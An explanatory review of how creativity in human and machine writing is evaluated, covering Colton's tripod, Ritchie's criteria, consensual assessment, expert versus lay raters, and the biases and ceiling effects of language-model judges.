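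Colton's creative tripod requires a program's behaviour to appear skilful, appreciative and imaginative. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would produce only pastiche. Colton denies that AARON is creative, because it cannot assess the value of its own pictures and Harold Cohen chooses which to keep each morning. He accepts NEvAr, an evolutionary art program, as creative when it runs automatically, because it evaluates its images with a fitness function.

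Colton also accepts HR as creative. It has the skill to form concepts and make conjectures, and he counts its measures of interest as appreciation. His evidence of imagination is that HR started with only multiplication and within ten minutes had conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. (A number is refactorable if its count of divisors is itself one of its divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors, and 3 divides 9.) Colton declines to call his own art program, The Painting Fool, creative because it had not yet shown all three qualities at once.

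These verdicts are sensible, but they rest on Colton's knowledge of the programs. The tripod doesn't specify how much self-assessment counts as appreciation, or what kind of search counts as imaginative.

### RASTER and iRASTER

In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Dan Ventura tests both frameworks with a program designed to be absurd. The Ridiculous Artist Supporting Thought Experiment Realization, or RASTER, is supposed to make black-and-white images of recognisable scenes, 450 pixels by 350. It works as follows:

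1. Set every pixel to black or white at random.
2. Pick a random picture from the web and convert it to black and white.
3. Measure how much the two images differ.
4. If the difference is above a small limit, discard the random image and start again. Otherwise, output it.

As the limit approaches zero, every image that RASTER outputs matches a picture from the web and so, on Ventura's assumption, is recognisable. RASTER would need about $10^{47{,}412}$ attempts on average to produce an exact match.

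Ventura uses one rating, recognisability, for both typicality and value, and gives RASTER no inspiring set $I$. This eliminates most of the 18 criteria. No image can be both good and untypical, so criteria 6, 7, 8a and 18 can't reward anything. Criterion 5 is satisfied automatically, criterion 9 is undefined without an inspiring set, and most of the rest become duplicates. The remaining criteria are average value (3), the share of good results (4) and the avoidance of copying (10a). RASTER scores 1 on all three in the limit, so it passes for any $\theta$ below 1.

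A generous evaluator could also credit the program with all three qualities in Colton's tripod, counting random search as imagination, the matching test as appreciation, and the production of black-and-white images as skill. Colton writes that software perceived to have all three should be considered creative, so the example counts directly against his position. Ventura, however, reads him as claiming only that the three qualities are necessary.

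A second version, iRASTER, makes its candidates by recombining and altering example images from an inspiring set, which should be much faster. Seven criteria now apply, because several that concern new results no longer duplicate others. iRASTER meets all but criterion 9, which requires it to reproduce the examples.

Ventura is sure that RASTER isn't creative and less sure about iRASTER. He suggests two repairs. The first requires variety, meaning that a program must pass a large enough share of the criteria. RASTER passes 3 of the 18 criteria, but only those 3 apply to it, and Ventura admits that its result could be read as either poor or perfect. The second is a nineteenth criterion for efficiency, $\text{ratio}(R,\,D \cup R) > \theta$, where $D$ contains the discarded and unfinished attempts. RASTER would score almost zero, but so would a poet who threw away a hundred drafts for each poem,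 while a program that always printed its first attempt would score 1. An anonymous reviewer suggested requiring slower work to be more valuable, which avoids some of this unfairness.

Lamb and colleagues object that Ventura disabled much of Ritchie's framework before testing it. Ventura left out the inspiring set, which made the criteria that use it inapplicable, and treated typicality and value as the same thing, which invalidated other criteria. They think the framework may still be of some use when evaluators avoid these choices. In response to a similar objection, Ventura correctly notes that Ritchie's rules allow both choices.

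The missing inspiring set seems the more important of the two. Separate ratings might not stop RASTER, because its images would be about as good as the web pictures they match. Those pictures are also the obvious ones to check for copying. Ventura excludes them from $I$ because they don't guide the search, but Ritchie's description of $I$ includes items that a program "is designed to replicate", and RASTER keeps an image only if it replicates a picture. With the web pictures in $I$, an exact match would score 0 on criterion 10a. If the limit allowed a few stray pixels, the score would return to 1 unless the evaluator also counted near-copies.

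### Terms left to the user

RASTER is a bigger problem for the tripod than for Ritchie's criteria. An evaluator can repair the criteria by specifying $I$, the ratings and a distance for near-copies, and the formulas then give a definite answer. There is no comparable repair for "imagination". In *Empirically Grounding the Evaluation of Creative Systems*, Bown argues that without definitions the tripod's terms can't be told apart from "trivial pseudo-versions of themselves". He points out that Colton gave The Painting Fool a module for inventing scenes and called this an imaginative ability, without asking whether inventing scenes in that way is enough for imagination. Bown still thinks that evaluators should look inside programs and that the three qualities are worth looking for.

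Better definitions help only if evaluators settle them before the evaluation begins. Lamb and colleagues advise this for every term, because someone who already knows the results can usually find a sense of "skill" that fits them. Evaluators should fix $\theta$ and $\gamma$ in advance for the same reason. They should also run the evaluation on a deliberately uncreative program, such as RASTER. Ritchie notes that his framework doesn't exclude random generation and suggests it as a baseline. If RASTER passes under the chosen definitions, a pass by another program means very little.

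Current evaluations with language models can leave terms similarly open. A prompt in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives a model a criterion and a definition, then instructs it to work out how the criterion "should be defined in the context of the problem" and to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions. Some flexibility is necessary, but if the model settles the meaning separately for each output, two outputs can get the same score for meeting different standards. This would be a particular problem if a developer used the scores as a training reward.

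## Human judges as the standard

Even when evaluators fix their definitions in advance, they still need human ratings. People must rate how typical and how good each output is to apply Ritchie's criteria, and researchers usually test an automatic score by checking whether it agrees with human judgments. Those judgments depend on who the raters are and what they know about the text. Published poets and college students can rank the same poems quite differently, and some readers change their choice between two passages when they learn that a program wrote one of them.

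### Consensual assessment

The psychologist Teresa Amabile began developing the best-known procedure, consensual assessment, in the late 1970s. It treats a work as creative to the extent that appropriate judges independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, give these instructions for researchers:

1. Choose judges who know the kind of work in question and have roughly equal experience of it.
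2. Have them work alone, with no training and no criteria for creativity.
3. Ask them to rate the works against one another, not against the greatest works of the kind.
4. Show the works to each judge in a different random order.
5. For a new kind of task, also collect ratings of technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, to check that "creative" does not just mean "well made" or "likeable".

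Nobody tells the judges what "creative" means, so the procedure relies on their agreement to show that they are responding to something in the work. If there are $n$ judges and the average correlation between two of them is $r$, the reliability of the panel's average rating is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.70 or more. With $r = 0.3$, three judges reach only 0.56 but ten reach 0.81, so a large panel can meet this standard even though any two members agree rather weakly. Small panels often fall short. In *CLIN* (2026), a framework for judging short Persian literary texts, the average ratings of five annotators had a reliability of 0.49 for creativity and 0.40 for originality. By the same formula, reaching 0.70 would take about 13 annotators for creativity and 18 for originality.

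Hennessey and colleagues equate agreement with validity in this method, because a work that appropriate judges agree is creative must count as creative. But Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, point out that experts can agree while using inappropriate standards or pursuing an agenda. This seems right, since agreement shows that judges have something in common but not what it is.

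Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether students could replace experts, who are expensive and hard to recruit. They had 205 students spend about ten minutes each writing a very short science-fiction poem modelled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. The poets were stricter, averaging 3.09 against the students' 4.47, but that alone would not change which poems ranked highest. The larger problem was that the two groups' average ratings for each poem correlated at only 0.22.

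The students' average was very reliable (0.94), but mainly because there were so many of them. The average of ten students would have had a reliability of only 0.58, against 0.83 for the ten poets. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.12 between two typical students and 0.33 between two typical poets. Adding more students would make their average more reliable without bringing it closer to the poets'. Correcting for the noise in both averages raises the correlation between the groups only to about 0.24, so most of the disagreement is not noise. The students shared a weak but real taste that differed from the poets'.

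Hennessey and colleagues now ask only that expert judges know the domain and have at least as much expertise as the people whose work they rate. Judges need not be eminent practitioners, and children and adults from many backgrounds agree well about paper collages. Too much expertise may even make someone a worse judge. In one study Hennessey and colleagues describe, students and their peers saw differences in creativity between each student's three artworks, but three professional artists' ratings showed no significant differences. Kaufman and colleagues similarly suspect that science teachers would judge a school science fair better than Nobel laureates would.

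Another option is to calibrate non-experts. Stephen Dollinger and Michael Shafran showed non-experts 16 drawings with experts' ratings, and the non-experts' ratings of new drawings then correlated at 0.91 with those of experts. This is a cheap way to imitate a panel of experts, but the correlation doesn't show whether the non-experts came to see the drawings differently or just learned to predict experts' ratings.

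### Professional poems and crowd workers

In *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (2015), Lamb, Brown and Clarke tested whether specific questions help non-experts more than an open request to rate creativity. They turned four published frameworks into questionnaires: Ritchie's typicality and quality, Pease and colleagues' novelty and value, Colton's tripod, and the IDEA model's measures of liking and effort.

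They collected 90 contemporary poems of 5 to 20 lines, all written by people. Thirty came from *Poetry Magazine*, which publishes leading literary poets, and 30 from small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The other 30 came from the beginners' section of a poetry forum, where a moderator described one poem as "dreadfully bad beginner's doggerel". Crowd workers in the United States rated the poems, using one questionnaire at a time, until each poem had 20 responses to each questionnaire. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −4 to +4.

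| Framework | Criterion | Professional | Small magazines | Beginners | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie | Typicality | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.23 | yes |
| Ritchie | Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 | yes |
| IDEA | Liking | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 | yes |
| IDEA | Willingness to make an effort | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.46 | yes |
| Tripod | Imagination | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.07 | no |
| Tripod | Appreciation | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.68 | yes |
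| Tripod | Skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 | yes |
| Pease | Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 | yes |
| Pease | Value | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.72 | no |

The crowd workers preferred the beginners on most criteria and ranked the professionals first only on novelty. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because careless workers would have given random or uniform ratings. Adding test questions and bonuses also did not change the pattern.

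The questionnaires were less reliable. "Quality" and "value" used the same two statements, but the beginners' poems scored 1.40 on one and 0.72 on the other. Either the ratings were noisy or the other statements on each form influenced the answers. The liking score also fell if a poem made the reader unhappy, which penalises sad poems that the reader admires.

Lamb and colleagues suspected that the professional poems were too difficult for untrained readers, since such poems allude to other works and leave much unstated. So they repeated the experiment with children's poems, ten by established writers such as Shel Silverstein and ten by amateurs on a website for family poems. This time the established writers scored higher on everything except novelty (0.77 against 0.08 for quality, for example), but none of the differences was statistically significant. A power analysis indicated that detecting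 them would take hundreds of poems.

This fits the explanation but does not prove it. The children's poems differed from the first set in more than difficulty, and 20 poems are too few to show whether crowd workers can tell good accessible verse from bad. Lamb and colleagues also assumed that magazine editors choose the more creative poems, which they acknowledge is debatable. Without that assumption, the experiment shows that crowd workers and editors disagree, but not who is right.

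When Lamb and colleagues combined the ratings from both experiments, all the criteria except novelty correlated with one another, at 0.65 to 0.99. The highest correlation was between skill and appreciation, two of the three legs of Colton's tripod. Apart from novelty, then, the frameworks may mostly have measured a single general impression. Novelty had no significant relationship with any other criterion, not even typicality (−0.05), although Ritchie treats low typicality as one form of novelty. Lamb and colleagues think that non-experts who call a poem novel may mean that they found it hard to understand.

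### Expert and lay readers of machine fiction

Language models have made this disagreement more important, because they write fluent prose that many lay readers like. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three kinds of judge then rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one.

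| Judges | Human stories | Model stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 lay judges | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The model judges agreed with one another about creativity at least as much as the experts did but reached the opposite conclusion, so agreement within a group doesn't show which group was right.

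Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked at which story features predicted the ratings. Experts rated stories higher when they differed in meaning from others written from the same three words. Lay judges and models rated such stories lower and preferred stories with more distinct words, which favoured the models' longer stories. Yet when lay judges explained how they recognised machine writing, they complained of wordiness and "lots of pointless adjectives". They seem to have rated stories as creative partly for features that they, or other lay judges, disliked.

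Expertise may not be the whole explanation. The "experts" were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, not professional writers or critics. They read all 431 stories, whereas each lay judge read about 14 on average. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. The experts would have noticed this repetition, but a lay judge could have found the phrase fresh. The experts also guessed authorship almost perfectly, so some of their low ratings could reflect prejudice against machine writing.

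The gap between experts and lay readers also depends on how the models write. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared imitations of well-known authors by language models and by writers with graduate training. Readers with the same kind of training strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked only from a prompt. After the models were fine-tuned, or trained further, on an author's complete works, both groups tended to prefer the models' versions. The estimated probability of preferring the model's version for writing quality was 0.58 for readers with graduate training and 0.70 for general readers.

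*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shrank the gap between experts and lay judges on writing quality from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. Experts' preferences shifted towards the models by 44.9 points, and lay judges' by 12.9. Experts probably shifted more because fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had put them off. If so, the disagreement in earlier studies was largely about a few habits of style that lay readers minded less or did not notice.

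Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences in taste across five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They described each story by 17 features, such as sentence length and variation in sentiment, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. They grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in their models. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, favored themes, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment. Literature students fell into both groups.

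The grouping used no information about who was an expert, which makes its match with expertise more convincing. But each dataset had its own stories and mostly one kind of reader. A feature can only predict a person's preferences if it varies among the stories they read, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories rather than the readers. A stronger test would have experts and lay readers judge the same stories, as Ismayilzada and colleagues did.

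### Lower ratings for novel ideas

Experts also have weaknesses as judges of valuable novelty, especially a tendency to mark down the most novel work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short research proposals to each of 142 scientists, who did not know who had written them. Scores rose with novelty at low levels but fell for the most novel proposals, much like the inverted U in Berlyne's theory.

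The scientists also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, by as much as 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Novelty had an effect of similar size. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws in nearby work and that scientists misunderstand ideas outside the established way of thinking. Hiding authors' names does not prevent either effect, and neither does averaging more scores if most evaluators make the same mistake.

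These results do not show that the low scores for novel proposals were mistaken. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they cannot rule out that highly novel research has worse prospects on average. To show a bias, someone would need to compare ratings of the same idea under different conditions.

In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) asked 140 students to rate an idea for a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to cool the foot and reduce blisters. Beforehand, half the students wrote an essay arguing that every problem has more than one correct solution, and half wrote one arguing that every problem has only one. The second group rated the shoe less creative, at 5.06 out of 7 against 5.76. That group also showed less favourable associations with creativity, relative to practicality, in a reaction-time test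 that used pleasant words such as "sunshine" and unpleasant words such as "vomit". The two groups did not differ in what they said about creativity when asked directly.

Personality does not explain the difference, because Mueller and colleagues assigned the essays at random and controlled for openness to experience, a trait closely related to creativity. They conclude that the wish to reduce uncertainty makes people worse at recognising creative ideas. The experiment supports a narrower claim, since the students rated only one idea. They did not rate a conventional product for comparison, so the essay about single solutions might have made them stricter about everything. But if the effect is real, asking judges to pick the single best output could make them favour safe ones, and reward models often learn from such choices.

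### Authorship labels

Colton worried that people would rate software's work poorly because they assumed software couldn't be creative. Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how much such assumptions affect judgments in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story in 99 styles. 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched a named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the labels swapped.

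| Judges | GPT-4's version chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Moving the "human" label from Queneau's text to GPT-4's raised the share choosing GPT-4's text by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. This changed which text most people chose. However, the labels named Queneau, so some people may have deferred to a famous author rather than to humans in general. Haverals and Martin ruled this out for the models by repeating the test with plain labels such as "AI-authored", but they did not repeat it with people.

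The reasons the models gave also changed with the label. With correct labels, they chose GPT-4's Cockney version 23% of the time and criticised it as standard English with some slang. With the labels swapped, they chose it 90% of the time, praised it as natural, and called Queneau's heavily phonetic version (in Barbara Wright's translation) a caricature. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a judge applied a consistent standard.

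One style required avoiding the letter "e", a rule anyone could check, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The models chose that version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% when it was labeled as human. People chose it 39% of the time with the correct label and 18% with the human one, although only about 30 people saw each version. Labels may influence people less when they can check a text against a definite rule.

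Other information about the author can also affect ratings. Hennessey describes an experiment in which students rated collages by children and adults. Ratings were higher when the students were told the artists' ages, even if the researcher had swapped them. Researchers can easily hide such information in an experiment, but readers of a published poem usually know who wrote it, and may reasonably care. Blind ratings measure the value of the text, but they are less accurate than labelled ratings as a measure of how an audience will receive it.

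### Mistaken judges or different audiences

When lay judges disagree with experts, the lay judges may be wrong. They agree with one another less than experts do, they can mistake length for creativity, and in the story experiment they missed how much the models repeated themselves. If so, a developer should train on experts' ratings or calibrate lay judges against them, because collecting more lay ratings would measure lay opinion more precisely without correcting its errors.

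"Value" may mean different things to different audiences. Kaufman and colleagues compare the Academy Awards, where film professionals vote, with the People's Choice Awards, where the public does. A studio that wants to forecast ticket sales may do better to ask the public. Lamb and colleagues argue that creativity means little unless one specifies "creativity to whom", and Marco and colleagues doubt that good writing has a universal standard. A developer who accepts this has to choose an audience before collecting ratings or build a separate reward for each audience.

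Both readings are partly true, and distinguishing novelty from value helps to separate them. Novelty is relative to a reference set, so a judge who hasn't read the set can be plainly wrong about it. A reader who has seen only 14 of the stories can't tell whether one of them repeats the rest. It makes much less sense to tell someone who enjoys a beginner's poem that they are mistaken about enjoying it. They could still be wrong about the poem's skill, or change their mind after learning to read difficult poetry. That possibility hardly matters for a greetings card, but it might matter a great deal for a poetry magazine.

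Pooling the expert and lay ratings from the story experiment would produce a near tie that reflects neither group's view. If the two groups counted equally, human stories would average 3.02 for creativity and model stories 2.99, and a slightly different mix of judges would reverse the order. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would therefore depend on how many experts and lay judges happened to take part.

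### Growing used to a style

Even after an audience is chosen, its standard can change over time. Hennessey and colleagues describe all judgments of creativity as bounded by time and place, and Kaufman and colleagues accept that later generations may revise experts' assessments. None of the experiments with poems and stories followed the same readers long enough to observe such a change, but they suggest how familiarity could either raise or lower ratings.

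Familiarity can make difficult work easier to understand. If crowd workers rated the professional poems lower because they couldn't follow them, some might rate them higher after reading more poetry of the same kind. Familiarity can also make people tire of a style they liked at first. The models' phrase "in the heart of the" may sound elegant the first time and mechanical the twentieth, which would explain part of the difference between judges who read 14 stories and judges who read 431.

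Within months, a generator with many users could make its whole audience tired of a kind of opening line they had once rewarded. A reward model trained on their earlier choices would still favour it. Anyone who collects new ratings to check for this drift should include regular readers of the generator's work, because newcomers would still find its recurring patterns fresh.

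## Language models as judges

Asking regular readers for new ratings is slow and expensive, so many researchers now prompt a language model to rate or compare outputs instead. The results from these language-model judges depend on the model, the criterion and the wording of the prompt, and a judge can give every text in a batch the same perfect score.

### How a model judge works

A judge that gives absolute scores receives a text, a scale and a rubric (a written list of criteria). In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) tell the model that it is an experienced fiction editor and give it one of 14 criteria, such as narrative pacing. They explain the criterion and ask for reasons based on specific scenes, followed by a score from 1 to 10. A 10 means "publication-ready", and a 4 means that the skill "frequently misfires or distracts". They use a separate prompt for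 each criterion so that the score for pacing can't influence the score for originality.

A pairwise judge compares two texts and picks the better one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) ends its prompt just before the answer, takes the model's probabilities for the letters A and B as the next token, and rescales them to add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.30 and B has 0.10, the preference for A is 0.75. This method works even with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

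Model judges replaced human panels mainly because of scale. Liu and colleagues collected ratings of 263,911 stories, each 4,000 to 8,000 words. Rating every story on 14 criteria requires about 3.7 million scores from each judge, far more than any panel of editors could supply. Other researchers can also rerun a model judge on the same texts, whereas they can rarely reassemble a human panel.

Early results on other tasks were encouraging. Liu and colleagues cite G-Eval, a 2023 method in which GPT-4's ratings of summaries had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings. But a judge can check a summary against the original document, and has no such source to check a poem against.

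### A test on 200 stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Alessandro Tutone, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi tested model judges and automatic metrics on fiction. They took 100 human stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts, and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each from other prompts on the forum. People rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rated each dimension in a separate prompt, and the researchers ran the whole process three times. The table gives average scores for seven of the dimensions.

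| Dimension | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

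The judge gave all 100 AI stories perfect scores for creativity, value, originality, fluency, elaboration and effectiveness. People gave the same stories an average of 3.27 for creativity. When scores bunch at the top of the scale like this, which is called a ceiling effect, a developer can't use them to pick out the best story.

For the human stories, the judge's scores varied enough to compare with readers' scores. Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how often two sets of scores put a pair of stories in the same order. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, the judge's scores and the readers' scores put two stories in the same order about 62% of the time for creativity and about half the time for surprise, which is no better than chance.

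The seven automatic metrics did no better. Across all 200 stories, the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording is missing from the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost every rating, so readers tended to rate predictable text slightly higher. The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and elaboration. Length may explain this, because the metric detects repetition by how well a text compresses, and longer texts usually compress better and have room for more detail.

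The human ratings were themselves unreliable. The 115 participants supplied 441 evaluations, about 2.2 per story, and the paper doesn't report how well they agreed. If two readers' ratings typically correlated at 0.3, the average of 2.2 readers would have a reliability of only 0.49. Even a measure that perfectly matched readers' shared opinion would then correlate with the averages at only about 0.70. Correcting for this would raise the Creativity Index's correlation from 0.07 to about 0.10, which is still weak. The judge's correlation of 0.23 for creativity probably understates its agreement with a larger panel.

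Translation is another complication, because participants could read the stories in English or Italian and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, while the other models translated their own. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was therefore rating Gemini's wording. The researchers probably computed the Creativity Index from the English versions, so it would have measured phrases that many readers never saw.

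The judge's instructions may have contributed to the ceiling. For people, a 5 meant "excellent", but the judge's instructions defined it as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A competent story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. The judge also received each story without the prompt that inspired it, although usefulness depends by definition on whether the text is a valid response to that prompt. A fairer test would give people and the judge the same scale and information.

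Tutone and colleagues also compared how creativity related to other qualities in people's ratings and in the judge's. People's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise, which fits the suspicion that the judge rewards detail. However, people rated all 11 dimensions of a story together, so a general liking for the story could have raised every rating. In a preliminary test, the judge's ratings also correlated highly with one another when it gave all 11 in a single reply.

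### The preference for machine writing

Self-preference strictly means that a model favours its own output. Llama, the judge, wrote none of the 200 stories, so the paper's results suggest a broader preference for the way language models write. This preference was larger on novelty, where Llama rated AI stories 0.70 points above human ones, compared with a gap of 0.15 among human raters. On creativity, Llama's gap was 0.10, almost the same as the human raters' 0.11, but it gave human stories 4.90, which left little room to rate AI stories higher.

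People also gave the AI stories higher average ratings on 10 of the 11 dimensions, although only the differences for authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge therefore mostly exaggerated a preference that readers may already have had. The exception is surprise, on which people rated the human stories slightly higher than the AI stories and the judge rated them lower.

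One possible explanation is that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. Tutone and colleagues found that as a story's perplexity under the judge model rose, its scores tended to fall on all 11 dimensions, even originality and novelty. AI stories are usually more predictable, so this correlation could simply reflect the preference for machine writing.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* compared checkpoints from different stages of training in two model families. It found that post-training, in which developers train a model on instructions and human preferences, makes the model's own writing more predictable but barely changes which writing it prefers as a judge. Developers would therefore not remove the preference just by using an earlier checkpoint as the judge.

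Some model judges do not favour machine writing. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, model judges that saw no author labels chose GPT-4's passages about as often as Queneau's. However, they were judging how well the passages matched a named style, which is a narrower question than whether a story is creative.

Ceiling effects also vary between judges. Liu and colleagues gave the same prompts to three models and told them to use the whole scale, but 93% of Qwen3-Next-80B's scores were still 10s. Nemotron-49B's most common score was 8 (47% of its scores), and gpt-oss-120b's was 7 (27%). The researchers dropped Qwen before building their dataset. Using more of the scale doesn't make a judge accurate, since the two remaining judges agreed only weakly with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean identical scores).

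### Pseudo-literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for text that a judge would rate far too highly. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, he started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then produced increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

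The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. One ended "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum. Photons whispering prayers". Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' rating of it.

The starting sentences are deliberately flat, so a judge would be right to prefer a version with some atmosphere. The judge fails at the far end of the series, where the sentences are meaningless. The Star gives no scores, so we can't tell how much higher the nonsense scored than ordinary good prose. But extremal Goodhart predicts this pattern. Rich imagery and unusual words may go with good writing in a model's training texts, and Heilig's phrases have far more of both than any sensible writer would use.

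Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, accepted that this could "short circuit" an AI's judgment, but said it was not clear to him that people are very different. There is some evidence that people have trouble recognising nonsense. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated how much sense various poems made. Human-written modern poems scored 1.61 and human-written nonsense poems scored 1.71, not a significant difference.

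This supports only part of Shevlin's reply. The Czech readers gave both kinds of poem low scores for making sense and recognised the nonsense poems as less serious, so they did not mistake nonsense for great literature. Untrained readers may even mark down obscurity, as the crowd workers in Lamb and colleagues' first poetry experiment seemed to, whereas GPT rewarded it. Literary critics might behave differently. A proper comparison would require people to rate Heilig's own sentences without knowing their source.

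Even if people have the same weakness, it matters more in a model judge, because every copy of a model shares its blind spots, while a panel of ten critics is unlikely to be fooled by exactly the same phrases. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions, would be "ripe for exploitation".

### Evidence in favour of model judges

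A flawed model judge can still be better than the alternatives. Saakyan and colleagues found that a model judge's novelty scores matched expert writers' preferences better than an n-gram measure did. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result for questions about literary works, where model judges that had reference answers to compare with ranked answers much as people did, while n-gram measures did not.

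Which language model is the better judge can depend on the criterion. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) had two people rate 100 short Persian texts by humans and 100 by GPT-3.5, then used the average ratings to choose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o as a judge. On fluency in the human texts, meaning correct and natural Persian, Claude's agreement with people was 0.39 and GPT-4o's was −0.26. On the other three criteria, GPT-4o did slightly better on average (0.61 against 0.57). The researchers chose Claude, which seems reasonable overall, but these results give no reason to prefer it for judging only originality or flexibility.

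*CLIN* tested seven judges against five human raters on 200 texts from the same collection. For human texts, the judges' average correlation with the raters was 0.40 for originality, 0.34 for overall creativity and 0.07 for attractiveness. For texts by GPT-3.5, the correlation for overall creativity was only 0.20. For elaboration, counting the distinct content words in a text predicted the human ratings significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall.

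*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) studied the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes before giving a verdict. The model sorted 30 passages into six tiers, from literary fiction such as Toni Morrison's *Beloved* down to posts on the anonymous forum 4chan, and placed 24 correctly. Two of its errors were placing essays by Joan Didion and George Orwell in literature rather than the lower journalism tier, which many critics would consider reasonable.

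Distinguishing *Beloved* from a forum post is easy, and the model's reasoning showed that it recognised the author or work in six cases, including four of the five literary passages. Moëll therefore also damaged literary passages in specific ways. On a ten-point scale, simplifying the structure lowered the score by 2.8 points on average, making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3, and making all the changes at once lowered it by 5.6. A judge that only rewarded famous names would not have reacted so strongly, although a model that knows the original might notice that it has been altered. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.4 points, even though the model's reasoning praised vocabulary, so its stated reasons were a poor guide to what affected its scores.

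A judge may also compare systems adequately even if it rates single works poorly. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a judge and human readers rated 15 long stories by three writing systems. Across the stories, their scores correlated at 0.55 overall and 0.38 for style and creativity, and the judge scored them 5.7 points too high on a 100-point scale. Yet it ranked the three systems in the same order as the readers did. This is weak evidence, because random scores would produce that order one time in six.

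### Conditions for using a model judge

Researchers commonly suggest comparing texts in pairs, calibrating the judge against experts, using a judge from a different model family, and testing it with planted nonsense. All four suggestions are sensible, but some have better evidence than others.

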